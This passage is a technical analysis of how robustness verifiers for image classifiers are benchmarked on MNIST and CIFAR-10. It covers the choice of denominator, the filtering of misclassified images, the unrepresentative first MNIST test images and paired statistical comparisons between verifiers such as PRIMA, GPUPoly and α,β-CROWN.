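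| Candidates that survived an attack | 253 | 98.4% |

The 24.9% is the certified accuracy, the share of images on which the network is both correct and provably robust. Most of the 751 failures are ordinary mistakes, since the network misclassifies 711 of those images even when they are unchanged. The attack succeeded on another 36, and the remaining 4 are undecided.

The 86.2% leaves out the 711 misclassified images and measures only how often PRIMA can prove that a correct answer will stay correct. The 98.4% measures how close PRIMA comes to the attack upper bound of 253. A better verifier could add at most four proofs, so this network is nearly useless for showing that a newer verifier beats PRIMA.

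The last of the three percentages depends on the attack as well as on the verifier. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) lists the same 249 proofs for this network, but with 290 candidates and an upper bound of 290. (This is a different Müller from the one who worked on GPUPoly.) An upper bound equal to the number of candidates means that the attack broke nothing, or that nobody ran one. With those numbers, PRIMA proved 85.9% of the surviving images. ERAN's later table has the upper bound of 253, which raises the share to 98.4% with the same number of proofs. Neither source gives a reason for the change, or for the number of candidates falling by one.

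### Why the same images differ from network to network

Different networks misclassify different images, so the set left to verify varies by network. "The first 100 images" therefore refers to the set before misclassified images are removed, and the verifier may run on 98 images for one network and 40 for another.

This hardly matters on MNIST, where nearly all networks in these papers classify well over 90% of the images correctly. In the PRIMA paper, eight MNIST networks with tanh or sigmoid activations classified between 97 and 99 of 100 images correctly. If a verifier proves 60 images robust, it has verified between 60.6% and 61.9% of the correctly classified ones.

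On CIFAR-10 the differences are much larger. Among the residual networks in the GPUPoly paper, the number of candidates in the first 1,000 images ranges from 321 to 823. At the lowest of these rates, a typical set of 100 images would contain about 32 candidates, and each proof would raise the percentage of candidates verified by about three points.

Two of those residual networks, SkipNet18 and ResNet18, swap ranks depending on the denominator. Both have 558,000 neurons and were trained with DiffAI, and Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly on both at ε = 8/255.

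| Network | Candidates | Proved robust | Verified share of candidates | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet18 | 321 | 260 | 81.0% | 26.0% |
| ResNet18 | 372 | 268 | 72.0% | 26.8% |

GPUPoly verified a larger share of the correctly classified images for SkipNet18 than for ResNet18, by nine percentage points, but ResNet18 has the higher certified accuracy. ResNet18 classified 51 more images correctly, and GPUPoly proved eight more of its images robust. ResNet18's accuracy is higher by a factor of 1.16, which slightly outweighs SkipNet18's advantage in the verified share, a factor of 1.12.

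A network can have more proofs and a lower verified share. Suppose that ResNet18 correctly classified all 321 of SkipNet18's candidates plus 51 others, and that GPUPoly verified the same 260 images plus eight of the 51. ResNet18 would then be at least as good as SkipNet18 on every image, but its verified share would be nine points lower because 43 of its extra correct answers came without a proof. SkipNet18 misclassified those 43 images, so the filter left them out of its share.

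The published counts don't show whether the candidates really overlap like this. Since 321 and 372 add up to only 693, the two networks could have no candidates in common, though they probably share most of them because some photographs are easy for nearly every network. The 81.0% and the 72.0% certainly come from different sets of images, even though both networks started with the same 1,000.

ResNet18's lead in certified accuracy is only eight images in 1,000, too small to show that it is the more robust network on the whole test set. The example does show that SkipNet18's nine-point lead on candidates is not a good reason to choose it.

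Comparisons between verifiers on the same network are safer, because the verifiers have the same candidates. Changing the denominator can't change which one is ahead, but it does change how large the gap looks. On SkipNet18, GPUPoly verified 260 images and CR-IBP, a less precise competitor, verified 114. The gap is 14.6 percentage points if the denominator is all images and 45.5 points if it is only the candidates.

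### Counting a stable wrong answer as robust

Some researchers test only whether the label stays the same, so a misclassified photograph can count as robust.

Wan and colleagues define robustness this way, but their method excludes misclassified images. They modified three existing verifiers to make them faster. One of these, Neurify, did not originally check whether the network classified the image correctly, so their results show how much the exclusion changes the count. At the smallest radius, on a network with two layers of 100 neurons, the original Neurify counted all 100 images as robust, while the modified version counted 98, the number the network classified correctly. On a network with five layers, the original counted 100 and the modified version counted 99, which was again the number classified correctly.

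Wan and colleagues explain that Neurify treats an image as robust if the network always gives it the same label, even a wrong one. The results at the smallest radius fit that explanation exactly. At larger radii, the modified version often proved more images robust than the original did, for an unrelated reason, so those counts don't isolate the effect of misclassified images.

The discrepancy is small, three images in total, but these MNIST networks are accurate. On a CIFAR-10 network that misclassifies 60% of the images, stable mistakes could make up a large part of the count. A count of 100 out of 100 is also easy to misread as meaning that the network made no errors.

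Afzal, Gupta and colleagues use this definition in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* and attribute it to most prior work. They selected 1,000 random images from each dataset and ran α,β-CROWN on six networks. For one of the three CIFAR-10 networks, their counts of proofs, counterexamples and timeouts add up to 1,000, so they apparently dropped no images there. The totals for the other five networks range from 667 to 993, and they don't explain why images are missing. Readers calculating a percentage therefore have to choose whether to divide by the total in the table or by 1,000.

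Test sets come with labels, and an evaluation that ignores them counts a wrong answer as a success if no small change to the image would alter it. Checking only for this stability makes sense when a network is in use, because nobody knows the correct label of a new image.

Afzal and colleagues address a different weakness of the usual definitions, which is that some images reasonably fit more than one label. One of their examples is an MNIST digit labelled 0 that also looks like a 6. They propose letting a group of other networks decide which labels are acceptable, normally those that about 30% of the group choose. The network under test then has to give an acceptable label to the unchanged image and to every image within ε. This restores the check of the original answer in a more lenient form.

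Under the usual definition, only 6.9% of the counterexamples on MNIST and 1.95% of those on CIFAR-10 had labels that the group considered acceptable, so the leniency would affect few cases. The group also makes mistakes. When Afzal and colleagues inspected the results for one MNIST network at one radius by hand, they disagreed with the group on 13 of the 48 counterexamples it had excused and 44 of the 647 it had not. These figures concern perturbed images, but the network's answer may also be defensible for some of the images that other researchers drop as misclassified.

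### The case for filtering and the case against

The main argument for dropping misclassified images is that the verifier has nothing to prove about them, since the unchanged image is already a counterexample. If the purpose is to measure how good a verifier is, counting the network's mistakes against it seems unfair.

Filtering also saves time. PRIMA averaged 63.5 seconds per image on the ResNet with 289 candidates. At that speed, the other 711 images would have taken more than 12 hours, and no run would have produced a proof.

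However, saving time is a reason only for not running the verifier on misclassified images. Researchers can still count these images as failures without extra computation. Whether to leave them out of the denominator depends on what the percentage is used for.

Dropping misclassified images hides lost accuracy, which is a strong argument against doing so when measuring a network's robustness. An extreme example is a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels every image "cat". It is right on the 1,000 cats in the test set and wrong on the other 9,000 images. A verifier could prove that its answer never changes, at any perturbation radius. The verified share of correctly classified images would then be 100%, as would the share of all images with a stable label. Certified accuracy would be 10%, which correctly reflects how poor the classifier is.

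Networks with certified training show a milder version of the same problem. Müller and colleagues note the "substantial drop" in these networks' accuracy and refer readers to the numbers of candidates. After adversarial training, ResNet18 had 823 candidates, and GPUPoly proved 78.7% of them at a radius of 1/500. After DiffAI training, ResNet18 had 372 candidates, and GPUPoly proved 72.0% of them at a radius of 8/255. The radii are too different for these percentages to rank the two versions, but a reader who saw only the percentages would not know that the DiffAI version misclassifies 451 more of the 1,000 images.

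The SDP-FO results allow a cleaner comparison, because the radius is the same. SDP-FO's developers trained one small convolutional architecture for CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 2/255, and again against perturbations twice as large. They then verified both versions at 2/255:

| Training radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verified share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2/255 | 74.2% | 39.6% | 53.4% |
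| 4.4/255 | 67.8% | 47.8% | 70.5% |

The larger training radius raises certified accuracy by 8.2 points and the verified share of candidates (calculated here from the other two columns) by 17.1 points. Excluding misclassified images roughly doubles the apparent benefit, partly because the second network classifies fewer images correctly.

A further bias may favour inaccurate networks. The images that an inaccurate network classifies correctly are probably the easier ones, with wider margins between the correct class and the others. If so, they are also easier to prove robust than the images a more accurate network classifies correctly. The tables discussed here don't identify individual images, so they can't show how large this effect is.

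The verified share of candidates is a sensible way to describe a verifier on a given network, but it becomes misleading when someone uses it to compare networks or quotes it as the network's robustness. Publishing the number of candidates next to the number of proofs avoids most of this problem.

### Stricter filters

Some researchers also skip images on which an attack has succeeded. In its comparison with SDP-FO, *Beta-CROWN* runs the verifier only on images that the network classifies correctly and that a PGD attack fails to break. It counts the others as failures and keeps them in the denominator. This gives the same verified accuracy as running the verifier on every image, because no sound verifier could have proved the network robust on the skipped ones.

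Skipping images affects the average running time. If PRIMA's 63.5 seconds on the ResNet is an average over the 289 candidates, the average over all 1,000 images would be about 18 seconds, counting the skipped ones as zero seconds. Beta-CROWN's average times on the 1,000-image sets leave out the misclassified images, which gives a higher and more informative figure. Anyone comparing running times from two papers needs to know which images each average covers.

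Removing the images on which an attack succeeds from the denominator is a bigger change. The resulting percentage measures how close certified accuracy comes to accuracy under attack, and it can rank networks in the wrong order. This happens with two fully connected MNIST networks from the SDP-FO experiments at ε = 0.1. The first, trained adversarially, had a certified accuracy of 91.0% and an accuracy under attack of 93.4%. The second, with certified training, had 80.2% and 81.2%. The verifier therefore proved 97.4% of the surviving images for the first network and 98.8% for the second, which ranks the second higher even though its certified accuracy is almost eleven points lower.

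Researchers can also drop the images that a fast verifier already proves, which leaves only those on which a better verifier could make a difference. For the ResNet, Müller, Makarchuk and their co-authors report that kPoly, an earlier verifier from the ETH group, proved 245 of the images. If PRIMA can prove all of those too, dropping them from the 253 survivors leaves 8 images, of which PRIMA proves 4. PRIMA's rate is then 50%, although the same 249 proofs could also be reported as 24.9%, 86.2% or 98.4%.

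Those 8 images contain nearly all the information useful for comparing verifiers, and verifying them takes far less time than verifying 289. But 8 images is a very small sample, and the selection is biased. kPoly scores zero on them by construction, even though it proves 245 of the 253 images that at least one verifier could prove. A new verifier that fails on some of those 245 would not be penalized. The filter is therefore fairer when the verifier used for filtering is not a competitor and the new verifier must also prove the easy images elsewhere in the evaluation.

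Changing the radius can have a similar effect without removing any images. For their MNIST networks with tanh and sigmoid activations, Müller and colleagues chose radii (ε) at which DeepPoly verified fewer than half of the images. DeepPoly verified between 16 and 43 images per network, and PRIMA verified between 30 and 73. This choice leaves plenty of room to show an improvement, but because the difficulty was set deliberately, the percentages are weak evidence of how robust the networks are.

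### Were the 100 "random" images already filtered?

ERAN's table of PRIMA results includes two CIFAR-10 networks from the SDP-FO paper, CNN-A-Mix and CNN-B-Adv, tested on the 100 random images from the Beta-CROWN evaluation. The table lists an accuracy of 100 out of 100 for both networks, so the images were almost certainly drawn only from those the networks classify correctly.

SDP-FO's developers report accuracies of 74.2% and 80.3% for the two networks. A network with 80.3% accuracy has a 0.803^100 chance, or about one in three billion, of correctly classifying 100 randomly drawn images. For the network with 74.2% accuracy, the chance is about one in nine trillion.

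One could still suspect that the 100 in the accuracy column is just a careless entry, and that the images were an ordinary random sample. The attack results make this unlikely. ERAN's table gives attack upper bounds of 69 and 83. According to SDP-FO's developers, 53.0% and 64.0% of all images survived a PGD attack, which is 71.4% and 79.7% of the correctly classified ones:

| Network | Survivors in ERAN's table | Expected from 100 random images | Expected from 100 correctly classified images |
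|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Mix | 69 | 53 | 71 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 83 | 64 | 80 |

The observed numbers fit a filtered sample well but are too high for an unfiltered one. A weaker attack could also have produced higher numbers, but filtering is the simplest explanation because it also accounts for the perfect accuracy.

It is less clear who filtered out the misclassified images. The SDP-FO and Beta-CROWN papers each plot bounds for 100 random images, and neither mentions filtering them. The verified accuracies in Beta-CROWN come from 200 images, with the misclassified ones still in the denominator. In ERAN's documentation, an option called "b_adv" selects the images for CNN-B-Adv, which suggests that each network has its own list. Separate lists would make sense if someone had picked correctly classified images for each network, but this is only an inference from the option's name.

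The filter affects comparisons between PRIMA and SDP-FO. For CNN-A-Mix, ERAN's table lists PRIMA proofs for 50 of 100 correctly classified images, and SDP-FO's developers report a verified accuracy of 39.6%. Multiplying PRIMA's 50% by the network's accuracy of 74.2% gives an estimated certified accuracy of 37%, slightly below SDP-FO's figure rather than ten points above it. (The 2021 PRIMA paper lists 57 proofs instead of 50, which would give 42%.) For CNN-B-Adv, the same correction reduces PRIMA's 43% to about 35%, against 32.8% for SDP-FO. The two verifiers ran on different samples, so gaps of two or three points are too small to show which one is better.

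## Are the first images typical of the whole test set?

The first 100 images can represent the other 9,900 only if the start of the file resembles the rest, as it seems to in CIFAR-10. In MNIST, high-school students wrote the first half of the test digits, and employees of the US Census Bureau, who wrote more neatly, wrote the second half. For two of three MNIST networks, the same verifier at the same ε proved robustness on a clearly smaller share of the first 500 images than of all 10,000. For the third network, the shares were almost equal.

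### Who wrote the first MNIST digits

MNIST combines two collections of handwritten digits from NIST, the US standards agency, one written by Census employees and the other by students. NIST intended the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing, but the students' digits are much harder to recognise. LeCun and colleagues wanted results that didn't depend on this choice, so they mixed the collections. About half of MNIST's training images and half of its test images come from each.

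In the test file, however, the two kinds of digit form separate blocks. LeCun and colleagues write on the MNIST web page that the first 5,000 test images come from NIST's original training set and are "cleaner and easier" than the last 5,000. If they are right, results on the first 100 images are likely to be higher than results on the whole test set.

In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) found that the cleaner images come second, not first. They traced each MNIST digit to its source in NIST's files, which identify the writer. The first 5,001 test images come from students and seem to be a random selection from the digits of 250 writers. The remaining 4,999 come from only 48 Census employees and follow the order of NIST's file. Yadav and Bottou call these images very clean by comparison and say they contribute little to the total test error.

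The tracing was difficult because nobody had kept an exact record of how NIST's black-and-white scans became MNIST's small grey images. Yadav and Bottou wrote their own version of the conversion, compared its output with the real MNIST images, and corrected it until the two agreed. An early clue was the lightest zero in each version of the training set, which turned out to be the same digit. In the final version, at least three quarters of the reconstructed training digits differ from the originals by no more than one brightness step out of 255 at any pixel, and none differs by more than three. (A few images, 147 of the 60,000, first had to move by one pixel.)

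The conversion was tuned on training images only, so the test images provide a separate check. A small convolutional network trained on the original MNIST training set misclassified 0.82% of the original test images and 0.81% of their reconstructions.

The web page also contains evidence against its own claim about the order. LeCun and colleagues explain that they began the test set with students' digits and then filled it up with employees' digits, starting at number 35,000 in NIST's file. Yadav and Bottou found number 35,000 at the start of the second block. The page has at least one other small error, giving the size of the student collection as 58,527 digits instead of 58,646. LeCun and colleagues probably mixed up the two halves in their sentence about the first 5,000 images.

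Students wrote all of the first 100, 500 and 1,000 MNIST test images. LeCun and colleagues deliberately mixed students' digits with employees', but taking images from the start of the test file undoes that mixing and gives the network a different mixture from the one it learnt from. According to Yadav and Bottou, the training file alternates between students and employees for its first 58,100 images, so the first 100 training images contain equal numbers of both.

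The start of the test file at least contains a wide range of handwriting. If the 250 students contributed equally, 100 random digits would come from about 80 of them. The employees' digits are grouped by writer, with an average of 104 test digits per person, so 100 consecutive images from the second half would be cleaner but would typically come from only two or three people.

Even the full test set is only a sample of a larger one. LeCun and colleagues assembled 60,000 test digits and published 10,000. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the missing 50,000 and found slightly higher error rates on them. A small convolutional network misclassified 1.08% of the missing digits, against 0.82% of the published ones. For a network with one hidden layer of 800 units, the rates were 2.02% and 1.61%. Yadav and Bottou attribute such differences to researchers testing on the same 10,000 images for 25 years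 and keeping the models that did well. These are ordinary error rates, and nobody has shown that certified accuracy shifts in the same way, but a result on all 10,000 images may still be slightly too high.

### The order of CIFAR-10

Nothing on the CIFAR-10 web page suggests a similar division. Krizhevsky says the 1,000 test images of each class were randomly selected. The full test set is therefore balanced by class, but the first 100 images may not be. Krizhevsky says the training images are in random order but doesn't mention the order of the test images.

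The GPUPoly results from Müller and colleagues make it very unlikely that the CIFAR-10 test file is sorted by class. Three of their networks classified 56.4%, 45.2% and 46.4% of the first 500 images correctly, and 56.1%, 46.0% and 46.2% of all 10,000. If the file were sorted, the first 500 images would all come from one class. Networks usually classify some classes much more accurately than others, so accuracy on a single class would be unlikely to match the overall accuracy of all three networks to within a percentage point.

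A random order doesn't guarantee ten images of each class among the first 100. The number from any one class would have a standard deviation of about three, so five images of one class and fifteen of another wouldn't be unusual. This affects the result if the verifier proves robustness more often for some classes than for others. ETH Zurich includes the same 100 images with ERAN, so every group that uses them has the same mixture of classes, and repeating the experiment in another paper doesn't average out the imbalance.

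### The same networks on 500 and on 10,000 images

Knowing who wrote the digits isn't enough to measure how much the choice of images changes a verification result, which requires verifying the same network on both the first images and the full test set. Müller and colleagues did this for six networks, though for a different purpose.

The main GPUPoly experiment used all 10,000 test images. A comparison with the much slower original DeepPoly used only the first 500, with the same values of ε. The comparison gives a single count of proofs per network because the two verifiers have the same precision. The network, the radius and the strength of the verifier are therefore the same in both experiments, and only the images differ.

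The table compares certified accuracy on the two sets of images. Müller and colleagues published the counts, and the percentages and standard errors were calculated from those counts for this report.

| Network | ε | All 10,000 | First 500 | Gap in points | Standard error in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500 | 8/255 | 72.9% | 66.8% | −6.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 8/255 | 88.9% | 85.6% | −3.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
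| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 88.1% | 88.2% | +0.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 6×500 | 1/500 | 45.2% | 43.8% | −1.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 8/255 | 26.5% | 25.4% | −1.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 28.4% | 27.6% | −0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Some gap would appear even if the first 500 images were a perfectly random sample. The standard error gives the typical size of such a gap:

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

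In this formula, p is the certified accuracy on the full test set, n is the number of images in the sample (500), and N is the number in the full set (10,000). The first fraction is the usual formula for a percentage, which Yadav and Bottou also use for their error rates. The second corrects for drawing the sample from a limited number of images, and at n = 500 it reduces the standard error by about 2.5%.

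For the MNIST network 6×500, p is 0.7291, so the standard error is √(0.7291 × 0.2709/500 × 9,500/9,999) = 0.0194, or 1.9 percentage points. About two thirds of random samples would give a result within one standard error of the full-set figure, and about 95% within two.

By that measure, the CIFAR-10 gaps are unremarkable, since all three are smaller than one standard error. The first 500 images gave slightly low results for every network, but a random 500 would often do the same.

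Two of the MNIST gaps are harder to attribute to chance. The 6×500 network had 334 proofs among 500 images, where about 365 would be expected at its full-set rate. A random sample would be that far off, in either direction, only about once in 600 draws. ConvSuper had 428 proofs where 444 would be expected, and a gap that large would occur about once in 55 draws.

Testing six networks gives six chances for an unusual gap. The probability that at least one would be as far off as 6×500 is still at most about 1%, regardless of how closely the networks' results are related.

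The three MNIST networks' results are probably closely related, because all three were tested on the same 500 digits. A carelessly written 4 is likely to be difficult for every network. The same 16 digits could account for all of ConvSuper's shortfall and half of 6×500's. ConvSuper therefore adds much less evidence than a second, independent set of images would. For the same reason, the three CIFAR-10 results shouldn't count as three separate signs that networks score lower on the slice than on the whole test set.

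The convention also uses only 100 images. With 100 random images, the standard errors would be about 2.3 times as large as with 500, or 4.4 points for the MNIST 6×500 network and 5.0 points for the CIFAR-10 network. A six-point gap on the MNIST network would then be only 1.4 standard errors, well within the range of chance.

### Harder to prove robust, but not harder to classify

The network didn't make more ordinary mistakes on the first 500 images, though one would expect it to if students' digits are harder. The next table splits certified accuracy into the network's ordinary accuracy and the verified share of candidates.

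| Network | Accuracy, all 10,000 | Accuracy, first 500 | Verified share of candidates, all 10,000 | Verified share of candidates, first 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 74.1% | 67.7% |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 99.0% | 99.0% | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 97.0% | 97.4% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 6×500 | 56.1% | 56.4% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 46.0% | 45.2% | 57.6% | 56.2% |
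| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 46.2% | 46.4% | 61.5% | 59.5% |

The MNIST networks were about as accurate on the first 500 images as on the full set. The whole shortfall comes from correct answers that the verifier couldn't prove robust, so dropping misclassified images doesn't remove it. For 6×500, the gap grows slightly, from 6.1 points to 6.3. On CIFAR-10, dropping misclassified images also widens the gaps, to between 1.4 and 2.9 points. But only 226 to 282 of the first 500 CIFAR-10 images remain as candidates, so the standard errors grow too, and the largest of these gaps is still only about 1.3 standard errors.

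A set of digits can be harder to prove robust without being harder to classify. A network can classify an untidy digit correctly but score the right class only slightly above the next one. A small perturbation, or a slightly loose bound, can use up that margin. If this is the explanation, untidy digits would lower the number of proofs well before they raised the number of mistakes.

The networks' ordinary mistakes still don't fit well with the explanation based on students' and employees' handwriting. The MNIST 6×500 network made 156 mistakes on the full test set. If nearly all of them were on students' digits, the first 500 images should contain about 15 mistakes, but they contain 7. For ConvBig, the same calculation gives about 30, but the actual number is 13. Perhaps employees' digits cause more of these networks' mistakes than Yadav and Bottou's remark suggests, or perhaps the first 500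 students' digits are easier to recognise than the other 4,501. Either way, handwriting is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the missing proofs.

If the first 500 images represent the students' half, the full-set counts imply a result for the employees' half too. For 6×500, a rate of 66.8% on the first 5,001 images would mean about 3,341 proofs. The remaining 3,950 proofs would have to come from the other 4,999 images, a rate of 79%. The same calculation for ConvSuper gives 86% on students' digits and 92% on employees' digits. These estimates are rough, since the 12-point difference for 6×500 has a standard error of about four points.

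Müller and colleagues published only the totals, but someone could check directly whether the first images are typical by running GPUPoly on the full MNIST test set and reporting the first 5,001 images separately from the rest. For ConvSuper, this should take less than an hour at the speed they measured.

It is also unclear why ConvBig shows no gap. Unlike the other two MNIST networks, it had certified training, which might make a network's margins less sensitive to untidy handwriting. However, ε was also almost ten times as large for ConvBig, and a different radius could make different digits difficult. Three networks are too few to separate these explanations. ConvBig may also have a small gap, since its standard error is 1.4 points and a true shortfall of one or two points could easily go unnoticed.

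Among the CIFAR-10 networks, ConvBig and ConvLarge are easier to compare because both were trained with DiffAI and GPUPoly tested both at 8/255. Both networks score slightly lower on the first 500 images than on the full test set, but the gap between them hardly changes. ConvLarge leads by 2.2 points on the first 500 images and by 1.9 points on the full set.

### Results that only look comparable

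Published results for other networks sometimes seem to offer the same kind of test. ETH Zurich's documentation for ERAN reports that DeepPoly verified 43% of the candidates in the first 100 images for ConvBig, an MNIST network trained with DiffAI, at ε = 0.3. GPUPoly, which has the same precision, verified 90.8% of the candidates in the full test set for a network with the same name, architecture, type of training and ε. If these were the same network, the first 100 images would be very unrepresentative.

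The two papers must have used different weights, presumably from separate training runs. GPUPoly's ConvBig had 487 candidates in the first 500 images, and GPUPoly left only 46 of them unproved. At least 87 of the candidates must be among the first 100 images, because the other 400 images can supply at most 400. Proving 43% of 87 candidates would leave about 50 unproved in the first 100 images alone, more than GPUPoly left unproved in all 500.

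ERAN's results for PRIMA, the more precise verifier from the same group, include another MNIST ConvBig network trained with DiffAI. PRIMA proved this network robust on 775 of the first 1,000 images (77.5%) at ε = 0.3, while GPUPoly proved its network robust on 88.1% of the full test set. But PRIMA's network misclassified 71 of those 1,000 images. GPUPoly's network misclassified 13 of the first 500 and 297 of all 10,000, so it would normally misclassify about 30 in 1,000. This gap, too, is due much more to differences between the networks than to the choice of images.

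Two results that share a network name, such as ConvBig, may not be for the same network. The number of images that the network classifies correctly is a useful check, because it doesn't depend on the verifier or on ε. If the counts differ on the same images, the weights or the preprocessing almost certainly differ too. The check only works if both papers publish the counts.

GPUPoly's residual networks can't help either, because Müller and colleagues never verified them on the full test set.

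### Subsets of CIFAR-10 in randomized smoothing

Research on randomized smoothing, which gets its guarantees in another way, includes a comparison of three sample sizes. A smoothed classifier processes thousands of copies of an image with random noise added and predicts the most common answer. Statistics then give a radius within which that prediction can't change, with a small probability of error. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) developed a version that first learns which parts of the image matter, so that it can use less noise.

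Lyu and colleagues used only 200 CIFAR-10 images for most of their experiments, to save computation. Their method took about 26 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100, so all 10,000 images would take three days for each trained network. On the 200 images, the standard method performed worse than its developers, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, had reported in 2019. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller subset, and repeated part of the evaluation on 500 images and on all 10,000.

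Lyu and colleagues also noticed that the code released by Cohen and his co-authors uses 500 images, although the 2019 paper describes the full test set. They used the original training settings and got accuracies on those 500 images very close to the published ones. Someone who read only the 2019 paper would have thought its results covered the full test set.

The table gives the accuracy of the paper's own method at different noise levels, averaged over three training runs. This is accuracy at radius zero, so the smoothed classifier only has to classify the image itself correctly. The figures therefore show how the choice of images affects accuracy, and don't measure robustness to any perturbation.

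| Noise level | 200 images | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 78.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.25 | 72.6% | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| 0.5 | 64.0% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 49.3% | 50.5% | 51.5% |

Lyu and colleagues also tested the standard method in the same way, with both its original settings and better ones, bringing the total to twelve comparisons. The results on 200 images were lower than the full-set results in all twelve, by 1.8 to 6.6 points and by 3.4 points on average. On 500 images they were also lower every time, but only by 0.6 to 2.0 points.

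All twelve results are low, but they share the same images, so as evidence of a bias they are closer to one observation than to twelve. The formula above gives a standard error of roughly three points for 200 random images and two points for 500. All the gaps on 500 images are within one standard error. On 200 images they range from 0.5 to 2.2 standard errors, so that subset was somewhat unlucky but not extraordinary. The appendix doesn't describe either subset as the start of the test file, so these gaps are evidence of how much a small subset can differ from the full test set, not of how typical the first images are.

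The subset of 200 also affected comparisons between methods. At a noise level of 0.25, the standard method scored 70.7% with its original settings and 70.6% with better settings, so the change appeared to make no difference. On the full test set, the scores were 73.7% and 77.2%. At a noise level of 0.12, the standard method with better settings was half a point ahead of the new method on 200 images and 0.7 points behind it on 10,000.

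The paper's error bars don't account for this. For the standard method with better settings, at a noise level of 0.25, the result on 200 images was 70.6% with a standard deviation of 1.0 across training runs. The full-set result was 6.6 points higher. The standard deviation measures how much the result varies between training runs, and every run was evaluated on the same 200 images, so repeating the training can't show that those images are unusual.

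### What a longer slice would change

For MNIST, the evidence suggests that results from the start of the file are too low, at least for networks with ordinary training. The MNIST web page would lead a reader to expect the opposite. The size of the bias is uncertain. It was about six points for one network and three for another, with a good deal of random variation in both figures, and it was absent for the one network with certified training. So nobody can correct an MNIST result on the first 100 images by adding a fixed number of points.

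Verifying the first 1,000 images instead of the first 100 would reduce chance variation but wouldn't remove this bias, because the first 1,000 are all students' digits. Employees' digits only begin after image 5,001. For 6×500, the standard error would fall from 1.9 points with 500 images to 1.3 with 1,000, but a bias of six points, if it is real, would not change. The larger sample would give a more precise estimate of certified accuracy on students' digits, not on the whole test set.

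A six-point bias matters most when someone compares a result on the first 100 images with one on all 10,000. DeepPoly's lead over DeepZ on the older ConvBig network at ε = 0.3 is also six points. If two groups reported on different sets of images, the difference in handwriting could hide an improvement that large or make one appear where there is none.

On CIFAR-10, the first 500 images also gave results about one point below the full-set figure, but chance easily explains a gap of that size. Nothing known about the CIFAR-10 file suggests that later images differ from earlier ones, so a longer slice should bring the result closer to the full-set figure, as a larger random sample would.

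## Can verifiers be compared fairly on a fixed set of images?

Two verifiers can be compared fairly on the first 100 images even if those images aren't typical. If both verifiers are run on the same network at the same ε, an unusually hard image is usually hard for both. The difference between their scores depends only on the images that one verifier proves robust and the other does not. This is the best argument for the convention. The argument fails if researchers adjust the experiment to suit the images, or if a reader compares percentages for different networks that have the same name.

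### Comparing image by image

Suppose verifier A proves robustness for 62 of 100 images, and verifier B for 50 of those 62. Only the 12 images on which they differ help to decide which verifier is better, because both verifiers succeed on 50 of the others and fail on the remaining 38.

Yadav and Bottou give a formula for this kind of comparison. They use it for the mistakes of two classifiers, but it works just as well for the proofs of two verifiers. Let n₁₂ be the number of images that only A proves, n₂₁ the number that only B proves, and n the number of all images. A is better with 95% confidence if

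(n₁₂ − n₂₁)/n ≥ 1.7 × √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)/n

Since n is on both sides, it cancels, so a lead of 12 to 0 is as convincing among 100 images as among 10,000. In the example, the left side is 12 and the right side is 1.7 × √12 ≈ 5.9, so A passes easily.

If the verifiers were equally good, each image on which they differ would be like a coin toss, and A would win all 12 only once in 4,096 attempts. The formula approximates this calculation, but it is too easy to satisfy when the numbers are very small. For example, a lead of 3 to 0 passes, though it happens by chance once in eight attempts.

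An unpaired comparison treats the 62% and the 50% as if they came from two separate sets of images. Each percentage then has a margin of error of about ten points, so their ranges, 52% to 72% and 40% to 60%, overlap. Testing the difference directly gives a standard error of 7 points, which puts the 12-point lead at 1.7 standard errors, right at the threshold. The paired calculation puts it at 3.5. A lead of 6 to 0 would still pass the paired test but would be less than one standard error in the unpaired one. The unpaired test allows for the possibility that one verifier received easier images, which can't happen when both receive the same ones.

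The paired formula uses n₁₂ and n₂₁, but result tables often contain only totals. Totals of 62 and 50 could also mean that A alone proved 42 images and B alone proved 30. The lead would still be 12, but the threshold would rise to 14.4 and A would fail the test. Similarly, on the MNIST network ConvBig at ε = 0.3, Singh and colleagues report 43% for DeepPoly and 37% for DeepZ, a lead of about six images. That lead passes the test if DeepPoly alone proved six images and DeepZ alone proved none, but fails if those counts were 10 and 4. A list of the images that each verifier proved would give readers both counts.

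Sometimes a reader can work out the missing counts. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared eight complete verifiers on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 sampled images per network and ε = 0.012 in the main analysis. König published how many problems each verifier solved and how many it alone solved. For α,β-CROWN and BaDNB, two verifiers that run on graphics processors, these figures imply the following results on ReLU networks:

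| Dataset | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN but not BaDNB | Solved by BaDNB but not α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,500 | 1,102 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 12 | 516 |

Each verifier clearly wins on one dataset and loses on the other, but "solved" includes counterexamples as well as proofs. On CIFAR-10, 2,364 problems were solved by at least one of the study's three graphics-processor verifiers, and only 102 of those were proved. BaDNB therefore leads there mostly because it finds more counterexamples. On MNIST, nearly all the solved problems were proved. A paired test can show convincingly that one verifier is ahead on one mixture of problems, but the other may be ahead on a different mixture.

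### How large the lead is

A hundred images show which verifier is ahead much more reliably than they show the size of its lead. In the invented example, A leads by 12 percentage points, but if the images are a random sample, the margin of error is about 6.5 points, so the lead on other images from the same source could plausibly be from 6 to 18 points. With 1,000 images, the margin would be about two points.

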